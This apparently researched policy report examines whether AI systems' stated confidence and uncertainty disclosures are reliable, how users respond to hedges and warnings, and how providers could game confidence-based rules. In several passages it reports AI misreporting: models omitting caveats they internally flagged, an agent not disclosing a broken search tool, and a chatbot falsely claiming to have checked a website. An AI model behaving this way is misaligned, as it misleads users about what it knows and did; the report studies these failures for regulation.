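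Better information often exists inside the model. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of language models contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The paper got much lower calibration error by reading the internal signal and steering the stated number to match. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They register internally that a problem has no solution and then fail to say so. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.1 for its *System Card* (2026), it found cases where the model internally represented a caveat as important but left it out of the response. (Those cases came from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged,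 mostly from an early version.)

If these findings hold up, a provider could disclose much better scores than the ones its chatbot states. An outside inspector with an ordinary account couldn't check how the provider produced them, because that would require access to the model's internals.

Stated confidence can still be reasonably good on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others were nearly impossible, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored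 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, scored 0.367.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on things other than calibration. A model that said 70% every time and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.21, worse than the random guesser. A regulator who wants to test calibration shouldn't rely on the Brier score alone.

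Harder tasks produced far worse results. In August 2026, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed the ones that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. By its own estimates, the model should have settled about 54 of them, but it settled 9.

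| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The calibration error is 51 points. A rule that let the model attempt only problems it gave itself at least an 80% chance of solving would have allowed nine attempts, of which three succeeded. The study's design probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because selecting the problems a model rates itself most likely to solve also selects for its overestimates.

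The scores still carried some information. A problem the model solved had a 71% chance of having a higher score than one it didn't solve. In principle, recalibration could use this by converting a score in the 80s to about 38%. But the 38% comes from only eight problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

### Asking the same question several times

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a clear sign that it was guessing.

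Comparing answers word for word exaggerates the disagreement, since "take it with food" and "have it at mealtimes" are the same advice. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

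H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight mean one thing and two mean another, H is 0.5, and if they split evenly over five meanings, H is 1.6. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's AUC for separating right from wrong answers averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

That is useful, but not enough for a strict threshold. Entropy is not a probability, so the provider still has to recalibrate it against known results. Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. And a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of zero.

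### Long answers have no single chance of being right

If a chatbot answers a question about a new medicine in eight sentences and seven are right, it's unclear what a confidence score for that answer should measure. An OpenAI chart made when GPT-5 was new counts factual errors in ChatGPT traffic in two ways.

| Model | Share of claims that are wrong | Share of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
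| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 and GPT-4o swap places depending on the column. o3's answers contained about nine claims each. If its errors had fallen at random, about 70% of its answers would have contained at least one. The reported figure is 22%, partly because it counts only major errors and probably also because errors cluster in certain answers. So "this answer is 80% likely to be right" could mean that 80% of the claims are right, that there is an 80% chance of no error at all, or that there is an 80% chance of no major error. A law would have to choose, and for the last option it would have to define "major" for every subject.

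Scoring each claim separately avoids the ambiguity, but the system then has to split its answer into claims and decide whether to withhold a sentence. Removing one doubtful sentence can leave the rest misleading.

### Answering "I don't know"

A confidence score also can't help when a question has no answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the right response is to ask for it.

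The researchers, most of them at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some had false premises or no known answer, and others depended on the asker's opinion or on recent events. The researchers deleted the information needed to solve some mathematics and science questions. They gave the questions to 20 models and used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

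Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped considerably.

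Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause, because it rewards correct answers and so favours definite ones. All the models they tested are now old, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about products on sale today. But their finding that more capable models don't automatically abstain better still holds.

The current evidence comes largely from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models have to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and declining to answer doesn't affect the score. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13, and that only four of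 40 models were above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

Most of that seems to come from greater knowledge rather than from declining to answer more often. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or half-answered. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. *Behold Mythos!* reports that its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for factual recall but 15th at avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same.

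Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad errors are. Taking off one point for a wrong answer suits a threshold of 50%. With the 9-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, worse than declining every question. (It might well decline more often if it were told about the penalty.)

Some models do decline readily. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third on this measure at 8%. A model can do well here by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the rest, so this figure needs to appear next to the share of questions the model gets right.

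A rule on confidence scores would need a comparison of the model's confidence with its results, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one in the hallucination sections of its own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations where users had flagged factual errors and reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

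### Agents

An agent that sends emails or buys things can take a wrong action even if every fact behind it is correct. A payment might go to the right supplier for the right amount without the owner's approval. Errors also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake only 82% of the time.

There is very little evidence on whether agents can estimate these chances. Khaitan and colleagues' study of conjectures comes fairly close to testing this, because the model predicted its chance of success before starting, then worked for up to three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. If that result is typical, an agent's stated chance of finishing a hard job is a poor basis for a legal threshold. But the conjectures were near the limit of what any model can do, and an agent may predict its success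 much better on a task like booking a train.

Developers currently rely more on rules about types of action than on measured uncertainty. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires its agents to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as some purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
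| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy made a big difference to the older model but only a small one to the newer model. As with the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, an inspector can test it without measuring confidence. It also shares that rule's drawback, since the agent must ask about a purchase even when it is certain and might not ask about a doubtful action that isn't on the list.

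OpenAI also ran a simple test of disclosure by giving models a task that needed web search while the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. A statement like "I couldn't search the web" discloses uncertainty without requiring a probability, and users can understand it and regulators can verify it.

### What an inspector could test today

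**Declared accuracy** is testable now for any system with an agreed set of questions and answers, but the rule has to specify the test. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI lowered the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. The changes may be fair, but buyers who read the page a few hours apart would have seen different rates, so a legal declaration should name the model version, the settings and the questions.

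**Calibration on a defined population** can also be tested if someone eventually learns the right answers, but the test requires many cases. If a system makes 14 errors in the 700 cases where it reports 98% confidence, its true error rate in that band could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.3%. An inspector would need a sample of this size for every group the rule protects, and small groups may not have enough cases.

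**A threshold for a narrow classifier** is also feasible. The inspector can use the logs to check that the system abstains below the threshold, then measure the error rate among the answers it gives. To be 95% confident that a mammogram system misses cancer in fewer than one in 1,000 cleared exams, the inspector would need about 3,000 cleared exams with no missed cancers, or a larger sample if any were missed. The system in the Dutch study decided nearly 16,000 exams on its own, so samples of that size exist. The hard part is following up the women it clears, and repeating this after a change of scanner.

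A threshold for a general assistant can't be tested in a comparable way, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask, and a long answer has no agreed event for the 90% to refer to. A regulator could still choose a narrower task, such as giving short answers about drug doses, write a test with a stated penalty for wrong answers, and require the assistant to pass it before the provider offers the assistant for that task.

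## Whether people act better when uncertainty is disclosed

A disclosure can change how much people trust a system, whether they rely on it in the right cases, and whether they reach the right answer. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. Suppose a chatbot marks its answer about a drug dose as doubtful. The patient may trust the chatbot less in general, which doesn't help her if she also starts ignoring its good answers. She may decide not to rely on this answer, which is a good decision if the answer is wrong, but she will take the right dose only if she finds it somewhere else.

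### General notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a notice much like the one in New York's vetoed bill. They gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

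The trial does not clearly show that the warning failed, because it had little chance of finding a benefit. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured how much advice students took, not whether they took the right advice.

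Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did measure that in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 American adults to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time by design. One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it, and another with the model's least certain words highlighted in red. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

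| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The reminder seems to have made people more selective, while the highlighting made them warier of both good and bad advice. With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, and the reminder raised this ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result among the twelve comparisons of this ratio that Bo and colleagues made across their tasks and methods, so it could easily be luck. Neither the reminder nor the highlighting significantly improved the ratio for the beans, or the accuracy of final answers on either task.

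*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it reviewed. It cites the experiment by Bo and colleagues as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This slightly understates the reminder's effect, since the reminder did change behaviour on the logic questions. But one marginal result on one task is weak evidence for putting a notice on every chatbot.

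### Accuracy figures and known weak spots

Telling people how accurate an AI system is can make them rely on it more without making them more selective about which answers they accept. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with an AI system's help. The system was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Showing people the system's accuracy made them accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. Their decisions still improved because the system was so much more accurate than they were. If it had been no more accurate than its users, relying on it more would probably not have improved their decisions.

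Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which this information helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. This supports requirements like the AI Act's that providers list circumstances that affect accuracy. But the list goes in the instructions for use, so it won't help a radiologist who never reads them.

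### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Of these participants, 114 got no AI help, and the rest saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

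| Group | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "There is uncertainty, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The first-person hedge raised overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points, a significant improvement. The impersonal hedge raised it by 4 points, which could be due to chance. People with no AI still did best, though mainly because this AI was wrong so often.

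The hedges helped even though the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, which meant that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. They worked by making people generally more cautious towards a bad system, but the same caution reduces accuracy when the system is good. With the impersonal wording, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right.

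Those figures allow a rough guess about a better system, one that is right on 90% of questions, if we assume people react to its hedges in the same way.

| What the system hedges | Share of people's answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% |
| Every answer | 79.6% |
| Only its wrong answers | 90.1% |

Hedging every answer loses 9 points, while perfectly placed hedges gain only 1.5. The calculation suggests that a rule requiring doubt in every answer could do more harm as systems improve, although people might react differently to a system they knew was good, and the first-person hedge did less damage to right answers. Kim and colleagues, who work for a US technology company, advise regulators against blanket requirements until there is more research. Their own data support that advice for hedges that ignore the model's uncertainty.

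The choice of words also matters a lot. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues tested how often people would use a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. But they relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, though the two "pretty" phrases mean nearly the same thing. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. If a law required chatbots to express their confidence in plain words, people's reliance on the answers would still depend heavily on the phrases used.

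People can barely tell from a chatbot's ordinary explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and judge the chance that its answer was right. Those who saw ordinary explanations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scores reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

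The researchers also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". They then selected the judgements people made when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers people then chose on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The researchers simulated the matched system from existing responses, so nobody actually used one.

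### Confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues had found the same split four years earlier with numerical confidence scores. They asked 72 online workers to guess, from details such as age and occupation, whether people in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the workers saw a calibrated confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

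Workers who saw the scores adopted the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. Without scores, workers relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. So the scores changed workers' reliance in the way regulators would want from a disclosure rule, but didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

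In a more realistic trial, pharmacists checked medicines in a simulated web-based task. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* compared an AI that showed its uncertainty with a "black-box" version that didn't. The pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time without AI, 93.1% with the uncertainty-aware version and 94.2% with the black box. The reported test compares all three conditions at once, so it doesn't establish that the 1.1-point gap between the two AI versions is real.

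When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, pharmacists also rejected it 96.1% of the time when they saw the AI's uncertainty, compared with 91.8% with the black box. They did better with the black box when the AI correctly approved a drug. The uncertainty display might still be safer despite its slightly lower overall accuracy, because a wrong drug can kill someone, while a needless second look takes a pharmacist only a little time. The companion study, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, found that pharmacists also trusted the AI more when they saw its uncertainty. A provider that measured only trust would have judged the display a success and missed these differences in pharmacists' decisions.

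*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. Five medical experts classifying blood cells saw an uncertainty score with each of a model's predictions, but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone can't prevent overreliance. That may be true, but the study had no comparison group without scores. The researchers also deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, so an expert who agreed with one of those was following the score.

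Other recent results are mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. It found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation mattered considerably. But it also cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues as showing that doctors diagnose more accurately with confidence scores than with AI advice alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no further difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

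### Why better reliance may not produce better answers

Accuracy rose in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but not in those by Steyvers and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, or Bo and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Kim's participants could search the internet. In the group without AI, 93% reported doing so. Among people who saw first-person hedges, 34% reported searching when the answer was hedged and 23% when it was not. A hedge could therefore lead someone to a better source. In the other experiments, people who doubted the AI mostly had to rely on what they already knew.

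Disclosing uncertainty often wasn't enough to make people act better. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The workers in Zhang's study were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. When the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few decisions.

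How researchers score reliance adds to the gap. Bo and colleagues counted rejecting wrong advice as good reliance, even if the person's own answer was also wrong. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right by themselves, so many of those who rejected a wrong answer kept a different wrong answer.

As with deferral, replacing doubtful answers helps only if the replacements are right more often. In the 1,000-case example, a user who replaces the 100 least confident answers with her own and gets 50 of them right ends up with ten more errors than if she had never seen the confidence scores.

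Disclosure helps most when the user has something the system lacks, such as a search engine, another test or a patient who can answer questions. For a chatbot, a link to a reliable source may help more than a precise confidence score. Blanchard and colleagues report that source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

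People also need to know where to check. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings inside a chatbot, describes a participant who asked about an online marketplace's seller fees. After a warning made them doubt the answer, they asked the same chatbot to verify it. The chatbot claimed to have checked the marketplace's help pages that day, which it had no way of doing. Only a second warning revealed this. This is one anecdote, but it shows why counting how often people try to check isn't enough.

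### The cost in trust

Providers may worry that admitting doubt will drive users away. Research on news and statistics suggests that this depends mostly on how they admit it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number, 1,484,000. Others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

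Average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was disclosed, 4.31 when it was given as a range and 3.51 when it was stated in a sentence. Only the drop caused by the sentence was statistically significant, and it was fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, but this didn't recur in a second experiment. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people. A numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

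That favours numbers over vague words, but readers may notice that there is a range without taking in how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and people thought the figure about equally uncertain each time. A confidence score doesn't help if people treat 60% and 90% alike. Zhang's workers did tell high scores from low ones, but they had 20 practice rounds first.

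There is less evidence on trust in chatbots. In one experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though these improved accuracy the most. The drop isn't necessarily bad for users, because the system was wrong half the time and people trusted it more than they should have.

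### Warnings seen hundreds of times

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session. Participants knew researchers were studying them, and many earned a bonus for right answers. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same notice hundreds of times and usually wants to finish a task. Bo and colleagues expect "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore warnings that are mostly unfounded, and they doubt their reminder would keep working over time.

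General notices should cause more fatigue than selective ones. In the 1,000-case example, if every answer carries a notice, about one in 12 of the answers with notices is wrong. If only the 100 least confident answers are flagged, two in five of the flagged answers are wrong. Someone who checks flagged answers will keep finding mistakes, which gives her a reason to keep checking. If the system improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, 49 of every 50 general notices will be on correct answers.

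Practice can also teach people to use confidence scores better. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was right and then learned whether they were correct. Over many rounds, they learned to adjust for overconfident and underconfident scores. They also improved when the researchers reversed the scores, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But participants got immediate feedback after every guess, which people may not get in ordinary use. A pharmacist may hear about some mistakes, and a chatbot user who accepts a wrong date for a battle may never find out.

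Evidence from ordinary use is scarce. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies are rare for AI advisers that organisations offer to the public. Bo and colleagues cite a study in a classroom, which is closer to real life than a paid online test, where a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model. Van der Bles and colleagues ran one of their experiments on the BBC News website with 1,531 people, but it concerned uncertainty about facts in the news, not AI.

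Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Lawyers have strong professional reasons to check their citations, and judges have punished some who didn't, so general awareness that AI can make mistakes doesn't prevent every error. But nobody knows how many lawyers checked and caught the mistake, so the database can't show whether warnings reduced the number of such cases.

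A large chatbot provider could fill much of this gap. Over six months, it could flag low-confidence answers for a random half of its users and compare how often the two groups opened a source in the first week and in the last. It would also need to check a sample of the answers people relied on, because people may open more sources without making better decisions. The FDA already requires makers of devices like IDx-DR to test whether their user training works, and a disclosure rule could require providers to test whether their warnings work.

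## Whether firms can game the rules

When a confidence score determines which cases a provider may answer, it also affects the provider's revenue. This gives the provider, which computes the score itself, a reason to distort it. Providers have similar reasons to game rules on warnings, declared accuracy and abstention, although the method differs for each.

### What each rule rewards

The easiest way to satisfy a duty to mark doubtful answers is to mark every answer. In the 1,000-case example, a provider that flags only the 100 least confident answers leaves 44 errors unflagged and might be held liable for them. If it flags everything, it has warned about every error, but a user with time to check only 100 answers must again choose them at random. A regulator could expose this by requiring separate error rates for flagged and unflagged answers. These would be 40% and about 5% for the selective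 provider, while a provider that flags everything would have no unflagged answers to compare.

An abstention threshold gives firms a reason to overstate their systems' confidence. If the threshold is 90% and each answer earns $10, a firm that raises the example system's 200 scores of 85% to just above 90% earns an extra $2,000, and users get 30 more wrong answers.

Fining providers for inaccurate scores only partly solves this. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models an AI agent that reports its chance of success, needs approval that depends on the report, and is penalized for inaccuracy. Suppose approval requires a score of 90% and is worth $10 to the provider, and the fine is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, as it would be on average under a Brier score. An exaggeration from 85% to 90% has a square of 0.0025, so the fine rate must be at least $4,000 to cancel out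 the gain. From 89% to 90%, the square is 0.0001 and the rate must be at least $100,000. Whatever the rate, a provider just below the threshold still gains by exaggerating, but a moderate fine would stop the largest exaggerations.

A firm can raise its declared accuracy by choosing easier test cases. The example system is right 91.6% of the time on a mix of 700 easy, 200 middling and 100 hard cases. On a mix of 850, 100 and 50, it is right 94.8% of the time, and the firm can declare that figure instead. A calibration test wouldn't detect this, because the system's confidence scores would still match its accuracy within each confidence band.

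*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates other ways a firm can make its reports look better. The firm can delay bad results, choose a favorable interpretation of an ambiguous metric, leave out part of the population, or report honestly only in periods when it knows an auditor will check. The paper doesn't estimate how often real firms do any of this.

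Finally, a firm can use abstention as a pretext for turning people away. A lender that doesn't want to serve certain applicants can say its model's predictions for them are too uncertain.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best real-world evidence comes from banks. New rules in 2007 let German banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 banks that took up this option, using central bank records of large loans from 2008 to 2012.

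Banks moved their loans to the new system in batches, as supervisors approved the models. Two banks lending to the same company could therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them.

The estimates also turned out to be too low. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk.

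| Reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported risk | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using reported risk | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Among the quarter of loans with the lowest risk estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Under the capital formula, reducing a low estimate lowers required capital more than reducing a high one by the same amount, so banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same company than other banks did. Using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

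A bad recession can't easily explain this, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old system roughly matched or exceeded actual defaults. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, on average 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew the real risk, rather than innocently winning the borrowers their models happened to be too optimistic about. The interest rates are less certain than the default figures, because the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

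Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched over, so there was no obvious moment of tampering. The understatement was larger for new loans, which had no earlier figure for comparison. Behn and colleagues describe this as banks using their discretion, and say their paper is not about outright fraud. Supervisors checked models one at a time, often with too few defaults to prove anything, and didn't see the interest rates.

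Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower, and compared each bank's default estimate with the median estimate for the same loan. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. On average, a bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave a default estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point.

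The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. It also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanent appetite for risk doesn't explain it. But the method can't show which banks were right, because it compares each bank's estimates with its peers' and not with actual defaults. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The 2014 paper says the bias could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33%, while slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* say it could cut risk-weighted assets by up to 20%.

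Some differences between banks have causes other than strategy. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave widely varying default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. The European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings at 65 banks and attributes some of them to unclear rules or different national readings of them.

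Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, tested EU banks' models on data collected between 2017 and 2024. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, models are miscalibrated for 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized businesses under the standard test. That test treats defaults as independent, although a recession causes many at once. Under more realistic assumptions, the figure is about 3% and has been falling. Likely reasons are better data and the more cautious estimates that result from the margin of conservatism required by EU law.

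### How far the bank evidence carries over

There seems to be no comparable field study of AI providers, so the argument that they would bias their scores rests on their having incentives similar to banks'. An AI provider has at least as much discretion as a bank, since it chooses the recalibration method, the data to fit it on and the model version to submit. If the middling cases score 88% under one defensible method and 91% under another, a provider facing a 90% threshold will be tempted to use the second. It can do this without falsifying a score, just as German banks did not have to rewrite old estimates.

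The risk of losing customers who notice errors might not stop an AI provider from misreporting uncertainty to its regulator. German banks lost money when borrowers defaulted, and still reported too little risk. They could charge interest for the risk they saw while reporting less of it to the supervisor. An AI provider could likewise use one score for its own decisions and show the regulator another. The banks' interest rates reflected the risk they saw, and an inspector could look for similar evidence in an AI provider's decisions, such as which answers it sends to its own staff for checking.

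The American method works less well for AI systems, because the chance that an answer is right depends on the system that gave it, whereas a borrower's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it. If one mammogram system is more confident than its rivals on the same exams, it may be more accurate, and the only way to tell is to check its answers against the actual results.

### Abstention as a pretext

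*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a disfavoured group without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their applications "uncertain" and puts them through a slow, demanding review until the applicants give up, so the regulator sees few rejections.

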